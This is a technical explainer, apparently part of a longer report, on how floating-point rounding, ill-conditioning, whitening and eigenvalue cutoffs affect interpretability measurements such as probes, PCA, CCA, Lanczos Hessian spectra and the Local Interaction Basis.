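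Their results do give a reason to avoid very small interventions. They estimated how strongly the model responds to a small push in its most sensitive direction. A single measurement gave more than 900, while the derivative gives 615. Averaging 100 measurements, each with a slightly different random nudge to the input, brought the estimate down to about 600.

### What the noise changes at the prompt

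Khatri compared the overall arrangement of the activations using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement apart from rotation and scale. CKA at the last prompt token was at least 0.995 in every comparison. Local structure was less stable. When the batch size changed in bf16, each prompt's list of its ten nearest neighbours overlapped with the original list by 95 per cent on average, which means that roughly one neighbour in forty changed. In fp16 the overlap was 99 per cent. The noise swaps neighbours that are almost equally close, so it affects methods that cluster activations more than methods that rely on broad directions.

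Khatri mainly studied *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and predict, for example, whether a text message is spam. Khatri trained 768 usable probes, each at batch size 4 and in one format, and tested them in the other configurations. At the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Changes in individual predictions can cancel out in the accuracy figure, so Khatri also counted them directly, using probes trained on float32 activations from the last layer. Across all the changes of format and batch size, 0.076 per cent of predictions differed between two runs. When only the batch size changed, the figure was 0.14 per cent in bf16 and zero in float32.

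The same change of batch size in bf16 altered the model's choice of next token for 2.1 per cent of prompts, 15 times as often as it altered a probe's verdict. Khatri's explanation is that most examples are far from a probe's decision boundary, while a model choosing among 100,000 or more tokens often has two nearly tied at the top. The probes also had easy tasks, and harder ones would put more examples near the boundary. A circuit edge that barely passes its threshold is more like a near-tied token than a typical probe verdict, so the probes' stability is weak evidence that such edges are stable.

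### Why a changed token is a changed input

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near tie in bf16. In one run, the model assigned 49.75 per cent to "know" and 43.91 per cent to "have". In another run on the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent.

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input. Once one run has generated "know" and the other "have", their inputs differ, and their activations would differ even in exact arithmetic. Rounding caused the switch, but the differences after it are responses to different inputs, and they are far larger than rounding noise. In bf16, activations after Khatri's third block typically differed by about 0.3 per cent of the vector's length when the two runs were processing the same token, and by about its full length when they were processing different tokens.

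The probes show the same split. At the 20th generated token, 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different tokens, and 0.15 per cent where they had not. The first figure was similar for every change of format or batch size that made the texts diverge, as expected if the difference in text is responsible. When the batch size changed in bf16, CKA at that position fell to 0.64, which a researcher could easily mistake for a reorganisation of the model's internal representation. To compare activations on generated text, it is safer to generate the text once, save it and give the same tokens to both runs.

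Such splits are rare in float32 but still occur. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The answers, which could run to thousands of tokens, diverged on more than 90 per cent of problems in bf16 and on 2.2 per cent in float32.

### When the format fails

Khatri sorts numerical perturbations by their consequences. A *benign* perturbation changes the activations but doesn't change any decision. This was nearly always the outcome for the probes at the prompt. A *behaviourally consequential* perturbation changes a discrete choice, such as the next token, and therefore changes the model's later input. A *validity failure* occurs when the format cannot represent the activations at all.

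Khatri discarded all the fp16 results for Gemma-3-4B as invalid because the model's residual stream exceeds the fp16 limit of 65,504. Every activation recorded from the middle of the model onwards was NaN, as was every logit. The third block's output was still finite for the prompt, so a researcher who looked only there would have missed the problem. The software also kept choosing tokens from the NaN logits, so the third block's activations for the generated text were finite but meaningless.

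*Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), from the training-software company Unsloth, reports the same overflow in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Bf16 has enough range for these models. Fp16 therefore adds less rounding noise than bf16 for models whose values stay within its range, but overflow makes it unusable for some others. Running PyTorch's isfinite function, which detects infinities and NaNs, on every layer would catch this failure.

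### The noise floor in each format

The *noise floor* is the size of the effect that rounding alone produces in a given measurement. For the activation vector of an unchanged prompt, it is likely to be about 1 per cent of the vector's length in bf16, 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in fp16, and at most about 0.0001 per cent in float32. The medians in Khatri's table are all between zero and about four times the format's machine epsilon, so a few epsilons is a reasonable guess for unmeasured models. For float32 with TF32 enabled, the fp16 figure is the safer assumption. These figures come from fairly small models at batch sizes of up to 16, and the larger, constantly changing batches on commercial servers may use other kernels.

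These figures describe whole vectors, and the noise floor for one feature or edge can be quite different. For example, a bf16 residual stream vector of length 200 with 4,096 coordinates has noise of length about 2. If that noise were spread evenly over all directions, a typical direction would get 2/√4,096, or about 0.03. But Khatri found that the noise is larger along directions where the activations vary more, at least among the top 50 principal components, so a prominent feature direction may get much more than 0.03.

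Researchers therefore need to measure the noise floor separately for each edge they study, for instance by patching in an unchanged activation and recording any effect. Testing whether noise of this size alters the features that an SAE learns requires retraining the SAE.

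## How ill-conditioning magnifies rounding errors

A bf16 activation vector may carry rounding noise of about 1 per cent. Depending on the calculation, a result computed from many such vectors can be far more accurate than that or wrong in every digit. Averaging shrinks random errors, while subtracting, inverting a matrix or computing eigenvectors can magnify them thousands of times.

### Forward error, backward error and condition number

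The *forward error* of a computed result is its distance from the true result. *What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) defines the *backward error* as the smallest change to the input that would make the computed result exactly right. The *condition number* is the factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative change in its input. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error.

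Goldberg's three-digit subtraction, which gave 0.1 instead of 0.0292, illustrates the rule. The result is the exact difference of the two rounded products, and each rounded product is within 0.4 per cent of its true value, so the backward error is at most 0.4 per cent. The condition number of a subtraction is the sum of the two sizes divided by the size of the difference, which in this case is (11.1556 + 11.1264)/0.0292, or about 760. The rule therefore limits the forward error to about 300 per cent, and the actual error was about 240 per cent.

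A large forward error can come from the problem or from the method. An *ill-conditioned* problem has a large condition number, and every method will do badly on it if the input is slightly wrong. *Conditioning of a linear system* notes that a better algorithm can reduce the backward error but not the condition number. An algorithm is *stable* if its backward error is about as small as the error from rounding the input, and *unstable* if it is much larger. The plain softmax program that returned NaN was an unstable algorithm on a well-conditioned problem, since slightly different scores would have had the same correct answer.

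An ill-conditioned problem needs more accurate input or a different question. Higham notes that once the backward error is as small as the uncertainty in the data, the answer is as good as anyone can expect. That uncertainty depends on the reference computation. If a researcher is explaining a bf16 model, its stored activations are exact, and a float64 analysis can recover the information in them. But if the model runs in float32 and its activations were saved in bf16, each value may be off by as much as 0.4 per cent, and a float64 analysis cannot recover the lost precision.

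### How squaring a matrix erases a direction

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The Läuchli matrix, a standard example in numerical analysis, has the rows (1, 1), (d, 0) and (0, d), where d is small. Its columns could represent two neurons and its rows three inputs. Both neurons then have an activation of 1 on the first input, and on each of the other inputs one neuron has an activation of d and the other has 0. Nearly all the activity lies along the direction (1, 1), in which both activations increase together, with a little along (1, −1), in which they differ. With d = 10⁻⁴, the singular values are about 1.414 and 0.0001, and the condition number is about 14,000.

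One way to find these directions is to form the *Gram matrix* AᵀA, which contains the dot products of the columns, and compute its eigenvectors. Here the Gram matrix has 1 + d² on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, 2 + 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸, are the squares of the singular values of A, so its condition number is about 200 million. In float32, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so all four entries become 1 and the smaller eigenvalue becomes 0. Even a perfect eigenvalue routine could not recover the second direction's strength, because rounding has already removed it from the matrix.

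An SVD of the original matrix avoids this. A stable routine computes each singular value to within roughly machine epsilon times the largest one, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ here. That is 0.2 per cent of the smaller singular value, so the second direction survives with two or three correct digits. Because the error scales with the largest singular value, smaller ones can have much larger relative errors. According to a guide on Netlib, an online library of numerical software, a singular value of 10⁻⁵ computed to within 10⁻⁴ may have no correct digits.

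PCA computed from the covariance matrix has the same weakness, because that matrix is the Gram matrix of the mean-subtracted activations divided by n − 1. In the example, the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix still differ by only 10⁻⁸ after the means are subtracted, about a sixth of the gap between adjacent float32 numbers of that size. A contributor to *When to use SVD and when to use Eigendecomposition for PCA?*, a discussion on the Julia language forum, explains that forming AᵀA doubles the number of digits lost to rounding. This hardly matters with 15 digits of precision and a condition number of 100. But a condition number of 14,000 already loses about four digits, and doubling that loses about eight, more than the roughly seven that float32 has.

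The covariance is still useful because a table of activations from millions of tokens may not fit in memory, while a running covariance for a 4,096-coordinate residual stream has only 4,096 rows. In float32, the covariance loses roughly any direction whose standard deviation is less than √ε, or 1/2,900, of the largest. The eigendecomposition still returns these directions, but their eigenvalues consist of rounding error and may be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Accumulating the covariance in float64 remedies this with little extra computation. The product of two float32 numbers fits exactly into float64, and √ε is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, below the precision of the activations themselves.

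### How whitening lifts near-empty directions

PCA lists near-empty directions last, but *whitening* hides how small they are. It rotates the activations into their PCA directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has variance one. If one direction has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷ that is entirely rounding error, whitening multiplies the second by ten million and the two look equally important.

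The *pseudo-inverse*, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none, has a similar effect. It replaces each nonzero singular value σ with 1/σ and leaves zeros as zeros. If rounding turns a zero into 10⁻⁷, the pseudo-inverse turns it into ten million. Researchers therefore usually first set a cutoff below which they treat singular values as zero. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), for example, drops directions of near-zero variance before whitening.

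Whitening causes this amplification even in exact arithmetic. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured it in networks that turn images and captions into vectors. In CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used image encoder with 768 coordinates, the 95 leading directions carried 66 per cent of the average squared length of an image's vector before whitening and 12 per cent afterwards. The 12 per cent is 95/768, because whitening gives every direction an equal share.

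The directions that whitening amplified held more than noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the length of a whitened vector mostly reflects how unusual the image is, and that six encoders broadly agreed on which of 5,000 images were unusual (an average correlation of 0.62). Independent rounding errors in six networks would not produce that correlation. A direction with almost no variance can therefore hold rounding noise or real structure, and whitening amplifies both.

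Too few samples can also create near-empty directions. Suppose 512 coordinates are independent and all have a true variance of 1. With 1,000 samples, the eigenvalues of the measured covariance will range from about 0.08 to 2.9, so whitening will stretch some directions and shrink others even though their true variances are equal. Switching to float64 does not change this range, but using 100,000 samples narrows it to about 0.86 to 1.15.

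With fewer samples than coordinates, some directions have no measured variance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares two directions in each layer of a language model after whitening with a covariance estimated from 600 hidden states. It adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue, a common safeguard known as a *ridge*. After the mean is subtracted, 600 samples can span at most 599 directions, and language models usually have thousands of coordinates. Every remaining direction has zero measured variance, so its eigenvalue is exactly 0.001 and the inverse covariance gives it a weight of 1,000. The ridge limits how much rounding errors are magnified, but it also makes the similarity depend partly on the choice of 0.001. Collecting more hidden states would reduce this dependence, but using higher floating-point precision would not.

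### Comparing networks by canonical correlation

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) compares two sets of activations recorded on the same inputs. It finds a direction in each set so that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations are the singular values of Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2), where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the two covariance matrices and Σ_XY is the covariance between the sets. The inverse square roots whiten both sets, so a direction with a billionth of the largest direction's variance counts as much as the largest. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when either activation matrix has a large condition number.

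*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applies an SVD before CCA and keeps only enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance, on the grounds that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. In one layer of an image classifier, 25 of the directions it found gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons. This cutoff is a strong defence against rounding errors. Noise that makes up 1 per cent of a vector's length makes up only 0.01 per cent of its squared length, so directions that contain only noise will almost always be dropped.

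Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that the cut still does not separate signal from noise well enough. SVCCA takes the plain average of the correlations, which counts every surviving direction equally. They found that many of these correlations kept changing after a network's performance had stopped improving, and concluded that those directions were probably not needed. They therefore weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. In a test on artificial data with a known shared part, the plain average without the cut fell as they added noise directions, the weighted average stayed nearly constant, and the SVCCA score was in between. They also mention that CCA accumulates small numerical errors, so they make its directions perpendicular again before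 computing the weights.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, gives the same score to all representations with at least as many neurons as inputs, provided the activations are linearly independent across inputs. With that many neurons, some linear combination of them can reproduce any pattern over the inputs, so CCA finds perfect correlations between any two such representations.

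The problem starts well before that point. Suppose two unrelated representations, with 512 coordinates each, are measured on 1,000 inputs. After subtracting the mean, each set spans 512 dimensions of a 999-dimensional space. Two such subspaces must share at least 25 dimensions, so at least 25 of the correlations are exactly 1, and the average squared correlation is about 512/999, or 0.51. With 10,000 inputs, the average falls to about 0.05.

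In CCA, independent rounding noise in directions where two networks have almost no variance often lowers the average correlation, while too few inputs raise it. A researcher can detect the rounding error by repeating the calculation in float64, and gauge the sampling error by shuffling one network's inputs and measuring how much correlation remains.

Kornblith and colleagues instead recommend CKA, which weights directions by their variance, so directions with almost no variance have little effect on the result. This weighting protects CKA from both problems, but CKA may miss a real difference between two networks if that difference lies only in their low-variance directions.

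### The causal inner product

A language model scores each possible next token y by the dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation vector for the text x and γ(y) is the token's *unembedding vector*, one row of the model's output matrix. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between the unembedding vectors. The model's behaviour therefore does not determine which concepts have perpendicular directions.

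Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed to settle this with a *causal inner product*, which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, language and gender can vary independently because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assumed that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice of inner product but leaves one free number per dimension, which they say they have no principle for setting. Setting these numbers all to 1 gives ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, which is the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors γ.

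Rounding is easy to rule out here, because a researcher knows the weights exactly and can do the whole calculation in float64. The covariance has no sampling error either, since it is computed over the entire vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2, the model Park and colleagues tested). The published criticism is about the number of vectors per dimension, which is closer to the small-sample problem.

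*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes most directions nearly perpendicular, regardless of their meaning. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the unembedding vectors exactly perpendicular. Suppose it did, and someone called tokens a, b and c "bleggs". The direction a + b + c would then be perpendicular to a − b, the difference between two kinds of blegg, even though the category is nonsense. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02.

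The critics then ran the code from a follow-up paper, which had reported perpendicular directions for hierarchies such as "animal" and "mammal". They got similar pictures for sadness and joy, for categories of random words, and for an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers.

One of the follow-up paper's authors replied in the comments on an earlier version of the criticism, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The author said that the sadness and joy directions, estimated properly, had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the chance level, but agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. When the team shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the hierarchies still looked perpendicular, because a parent category contains the words of its children. When they estimated parents and children from separate words, the effect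 disappeared with shuffled vectors but remained in the real model. This suggests that some of the structure comes from training, but much less than the first plots seemed to show.

Researchers also dispute whether the causal inner product is useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on unembedding vectors without whitening found no meaningful features, judging by examples. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening helps transfer concept directions between languages, using 17 models and four language pairs. They compared real whitening with a control that had the true eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Real whitening beat plain alignment 50.3 per cent of the time, and the control beat it 51.0 per cent of the time. In that task, at least, the true eigenvectors contributed nothing.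 Both results could hold if whitening helps mainly by shrinking a few dominant directions.

Researchers still use the method. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. Random vectors also produce values near zero, so such a value is weak evidence of separability. A value well above the chance level is more informative.

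Acharya and colleagues also caution against discarding small directions to avoid the amplification. In all 17 models, concept directions in the activations lay disproportionately along the low-variance directions of the unembedding vectors. Random directions also tend to lie along these, but in 13 of the models the concept directions did so more strongly.

### Eigenvectors that turn when eigenvalues nearly tie

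An eigenvalue can be accurate when its eigenvector is not. Adding a symmetric error matrix E to a symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖, the greatest length E can give a vector of length 1 (*Weyl's bound*). It turns each eigenvector by an angle, in radians, of at most about ‖E‖ divided by the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other one (*Davis–Kahan bound*). The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are therefore well-conditioned in absolute terms, but its eigenvectors are ill-conditioned when the gap is small. The same applies to singular vectors.

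Suppose two perpendicular directions have variances of 1.001 and 1, and an error e creates a false covariance between them. The gap is 0.001.

| Error e | Error divided by gap | Turn of the eigenvectors | Change in the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.006° | 0.00000000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32° | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 44° | 0.0095 |

An error of 0.001 changes the eigenvalues by less than a tenth of a per cent but rotates the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. At 45 degrees, each eigenvector would be an equal mixture of the two original directions.

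The first row shows roughly the effect of float32 rounding, which is harmless. Sampling causes a much larger error, about 1/√n, which is still 0.001 with a million samples, as in the third row. Reducing the angle to 5.7 degrees would take about 100 million samples. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) states the same relationship for subspaces in general, with the angle proportional to both 1/√n and 1/gap. An unstable eigenvector in a float32 analysis is therefore more likely to result from too few samples than from rounding, unless the eigenvalues agree to about six digits.

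### Sines and cosines in modular addition

Some networks have eigenvalues that are exactly equal. *Modular addition* means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock. It is a popular test case in interpretability because small networks learn it in a way people can understand. They typically represent each number a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few values of k, called frequencies. As a varies, the pair traces a circle.

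If a network represents the two coordinates equally strongly, they have exactly the same variance over all values of a and zero covariance, so the gap between the two eigenvalues is zero. PCA can still find the plane of the circle correctly, but within that plane cos(2πka/p − φ) has the same variance for every angle φ, so any two perpendicular axes are equally good. The pair that the routine returns may depend on rounding in the last digit, and a different chip or order of addition can give another φ. If a researcher interprets the first axis as a feature that peaks at, say, a = 17, that peak is an artifact, even though the plane is genuine. The network's neurons may prefer particular angles, but those angles can't be identified from the covariance.

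Errors are more misleading when two frequencies have nearly equal strength. Suppose frequencies 5 and 17 have variances of 1.001 and 1. An error larger than the gap can mix their planes, and PCA may return a direction close to (cos(2π·5a/p) + cos(2π·17a/p))/√2. This direction responds to both frequencies, so it looks *polysemantic* (representing several unrelated things), even though the network may keep the two frequencies separate.

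In modular addition with p = 113, a researcher can also remove sampling error by running all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Rounding is then the only source of error in the covariance. In float32, this error is far too small to mix directions with variances of 1.001 and 1. But storing the covariance in bf16 can change each entry by up to 0.4 per cent, several times the 0.1 per cent gap between those variances.

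Researchers can avoid these artifacts by reporting the subspace instead of its axes. For a group of eigenvectors, the Davis–Kahan bound depends on the gap between the group's eigenvalues and all the others. If the four directions of frequencies 5 and 17 have variances near 1 and the next largest variance is 0.2, an error of 0.001 tilts the four-dimensional subspace by at most about 0.07 degrees, however much the axes turn inside it. The matrix P = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the four eigenvectors, describes the subspace and does not depend on the choice of axes, so it is natural to compare P between runs.

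Separating the two frequencies requires information beyond the variances. In modular addition, a researcher can get it from the inputs by computing how strongly the activations follow cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for each k. Removing one frequency's plane and measuring the loss of accuracy would then show whether the network uses that frequency.

Whitening makes this problem worse because it sets all the variances to one. The gaps between them become zero, so PCA on whitened activations can return any set of perpendicular axes.

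### Ghost eigenvalues in loss Hessians

The routine returns the right number of axes for a tied subspace, even though the axes themselves are arbitrary. *Lanczos iteration*, however, can return too many copies of the same eigenvalue. Researchers use it to study the *Hessian* of a network's loss, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its large eigenvalues belong to the directions in which changing the weights raises the loss most steeply. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers don't compute the full matrix. They can still use Lanczos because it only requires multiplying the Hessian by vectors, which software can do without the full matrix.

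The Lanczos method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, subtracts the parts along the two most recent vectors, scales the result to length 1 and repeats. After m steps, it has produced m vectors and a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of the Hessian's, usually the largest and smallest first. In exact arithmetic, subtracting those two parts makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

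In floating point, an iterative method for computing a Hessian's eigenvalues can find the same eigenvalue more than once. After the method has found a large eigenvalue accurately, rounding reintroduces a small component of its eigenvector into later vectors. Each multiplication by the Hessian enlarges that component until the method finds the eigenvalue again. *Numerical stability*, a guide to a software library for Hessian analysis, describes these *ghost eigenvalues* as duplicates that pollute the result. Someone counting large eigenvalues to find how many steep directions the loss has would count one direction twice.

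A ghost eigenvalue is hard to catch by checking each eigenvalue separately, because it accurately copies a true eigenvalue and would pass a residual check. But in exact arithmetic, Lanczos from a single starting vector finds each distinct eigenvalue only once, even if it is repeated in the Hessian, so near-identical values in the output may be ghosts.

*Reorthogonalization* fixes this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. This takes work proportional to m²n for n weights, and the program has to keep every vector. For a billion weights, 50 float32 vectors take 200 gigabytes. The library therefore reorthogonalizes by default only in runs of up to 50 steps, so a researcher who wants it for 100 steps has to turn it on. The guide recommends keeping it on for runs of any length when the Hessian has many nearly equal eigenvalues, which according to the guide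 is common in transformers.

Reorthogonalization removes the ghost eigenvalues but not the errors in the multiplications. According to the guide, these errors are about 1 per cent in bf16 and lead to errors of about 3 to 5 per cent in the eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues computed in bf16 differ by 2 per cent, the true ones could therefore be equal or in the opposite order, and the computed eigenvectors could be mixtures of the true ones. For exact values, the guide recommends float64 on a model small enough to allow it.

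## Where to cut off small eigenvalues

A researcher who whitens activations or inverts a covariance matrix has to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero. A cutoff that is too low makes whitening amplify directions that contain only rounding error, while one that is too high removes directions that the network uses. Most software supplies a default, but it can be far too low or far too high depending on the matrix.

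### Numerical rank and the usual tolerance

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This definition is of little use on a computer, because rounding usually turns an exact zero into a small nonzero number. In *Getting different eigenvalues between using numpy.linalg.eigh() and torch.symeig()*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user computed the eigenvalues of a 3 × 3 matrix whose third row was three times its first, so one eigenvalue should have been exactly zero. In float64, NumPy returned 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for it and PyTorch returned −2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

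The *numerical rank* is the number of singular values above a chosen tolerance. For an m × n matrix, NumPy's default tolerance is σ₁ × max(m, n) × ε, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and ε is machine epsilon. MATLAB's default is within a factor of two of NumPy's. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the thread was 14.3, so the tolerance is about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and both results correctly count as zero.

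The formula allows for the worst case. No entry of a matrix is larger than σ₁, so rounding could change every entry of an n × n matrix by as much as εσ₁. If all these errors had the same sign, the error matrix would have spectral norm nεσ₁, and by Weyl's bound a singular value could move that far. Real rounding errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If they are independent, rounding the entries moves the singular values by less than about εσ₁, however large the matrix is. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the usual tolerance is therefore about 2,000 times the error a researcher should expect. In the forum thread, the larger of the two errors was about an eighth of εσ₁.

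The ε in the formula has to be that of the coarsest format used in the calculation, which may not be the storage format. NVIDIA's *TF32 Q^T L Q precision loss* uses a test matrix with eigenvalues from 2.5 million down to 0.1. An error of εσ₁ would be about 0.3 in float32 and about 2,400 in TF32.

### Absolute, relative, gap and variance cutoffs

NumPy's tolerance is a *relative* cutoff because it scales with the largest singular value. An *absolute* cutoff is a fixed number. A *gap-based* cutoff falls where the values drop most steeply, and a *variance-explained* cutoff keeps the fewest leading directions that account for a chosen share of the variance. Suppose a float64 analysis returns the eigenvalues 1,000, 10, 1, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹³, and the last is pure rounding error.

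| Cutoff | Rule | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Above 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 |
| Relative | Above 1,000 × 5 × ε, about 10⁻¹² | 4 |
| Gap-based | Before the largest ratio between neighbours | 4 |
| Variance-explained | Enough for 99 per cent | 2 |

The absolute cutoff keeps the rounding error. It also depends on the units. If the researcher divided all the activations by 1,000, the eigenvalues would shrink by a factor of a million, and the same cutoff would keep four directions. The other three rules would give the same answer as before.

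A gap-based cutoff doesn't work for many matrices in language models because they have no gap. *SMoA* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method, concludes that the singular values of pretrained transformers' weight matrices have long tails with no sudden drop to near zero, and that most of the tail is above numerical noise.

Variance-explained cutoffs assume that a network relies most on the directions that vary most. This assumption fails badly in GPT-2. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of the model's 768 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance after the third block, but that keeping only those two ruins its predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that keeping only the leading 32 directions at the final layer raises perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss) from 29.3 to 269. In three other models, whose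 variance was less concentrated, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered for the output. A variance cutoff may work in such models, but a researcher can't tell whether it will from the variances alone.

### Rounding thresholds and sampling thresholds

None of these rules separates real variation from sampling noise. If d independent coordinates all have a true variance of σ² and the researcher has n samples, the *Marchenko–Pastur law* puts the eigenvalues of the measured covariance between σ²(1 − √(d/n))² and σ²(1 + √(d/n))², to a good approximation when d and n are large. For the earlier example of 512 coordinates and 1,000 samples, the range is 0.08 to 2.9. The usual float64 tolerance for that covariance matrix is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. All 512 eigenvalues are far above that, but the differences between them are not evidence of structure.

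Researchers also apply the law to weight matrices. Training starts from random weights, whose singular values follow the law, so values outside its range suggest learning. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value and counts singular values above the law's upper edge as learned. It describes this threshold as approximate, because trained weights are not random Gaussian numbers and may have heavy tails.

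Singular values below the lower edge can matter too. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for values beyond either edge in three language models. A random matrix with four times as many columns as rows, a common shape in transformers, has singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 times a shared scale. Values of 0.3 and 1.7 on that scale are both outliers, and both are millions of times larger than εσ₁ in float32.

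Singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range can still matter to the network. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. It reached 46 per cent accuracy, but fell to the level of guessing when they removed singular values making up 80 per cent of the sum in those two layers. A fully trained network dropped only from 53.5 to 50 per cent after the same treatment. A Marchenko–Pastur cutoff would have classified the random weights as noise, but the later layers had learned to use the frozen layers' output.

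### The Local Interaction Basis

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB), which Bushnaq and colleagues developed at Apollo Research, is a useful test case because it combines an absolute cutoff with whitening. It starts at the last layer it analyses, where it uses PCA without whitening, and works backwards. In each earlier layer it goes through these steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the activations, form their Gram matrix (averaged over the data) and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
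2. Drop every direction whose eigenvalue is below 10⁻¹⁵, the default.
3. Whiten the rest by dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.
4. Compute the Jacobian, the derivatives of the next layer's LIB features with respect to the whitened coordinates, for every input. Form a second Gram matrix from these derivatives, rotate the coordinates to its eigenvectors and drop those with eigenvalues near zero.
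5. Multiply each new coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue in the second matrix.

The resulting coordinates are the features. LIB ranks them by their eigenvalues in the second matrix and then measures the edges between features in neighbouring layers.

In float64, εσ₁ exceeds the cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ when the largest eigenvalue is above about 4.5. Rounding alone can then push an empty direction's eigenvalue above the cutoff, though it doesn't always. The matrix in the forum thread had a largest eigenvalue of 14.3, and both errors were still below 10⁻¹⁵. In float32, the cutoff exceeds εσ₁ only if the largest eigenvalue is below about 8 × 10⁻⁹. With a largest eigenvalue of 5, εσ₁ in float32 is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, some 600 million times the cutoff, so the cutoff would remove little except eigenvalues computed as zero or negative. Neither the paper's description of these steps nor the README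 of *rib (LIB)* specifies a dtype.

The largest eigenvalue in a language model can easily exceed 5. Bushnaq and colleagues note that GPT-2's activations are unusually large at the first position. If one token in every 1,024 were 1,000 units away from the others along some direction, the variance along that direction would be about 1,000, and εσ₁ in float64 would be about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Activations can also have no component at all along some directions. For example, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so before the learned scale and offset, its output has no component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. If rounding gave that direction an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹³, step 2 would keep the direction, and step 3 would multiply the rounding error along it by about three million.

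Steps 4 and 5 undo this. Suppose the direction has computed eigenvalue d and unwhitened activation f, and the next layer's features change at a rate g as f changes. Whitening turns f into f/√d. The derivative with respect to the whitened coordinate is then g√d, because one unit of that coordinate is √d units of f. If the direction doesn't mix with others, its eigenvalue in the second Gram matrix is g²d, and step 5 multiplies the coordinate by g√d. The result is (f/√d) × g√d = gf, so d cancels even if it consists entirely of rounding error.

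The spurious direction also ends up near the bottom of the ranking. With g = 1 and d = 10⁻¹³, its eigenvalue in the second matrix is 10⁻¹³, while a direction with the same g and a variance of 1 would have an eigenvalue of 1. To match that, the spurious direction would need a g of about three million. *Variance Is Not Importance* proposes a similar ranking, by variance multiplied by sensitivity. Ranking this way protects the top of LIB's list but not the bottom, where the eigenvalues are so close that rounding can mix the directions freely. A method that stopped after whitening would not protect the top either.

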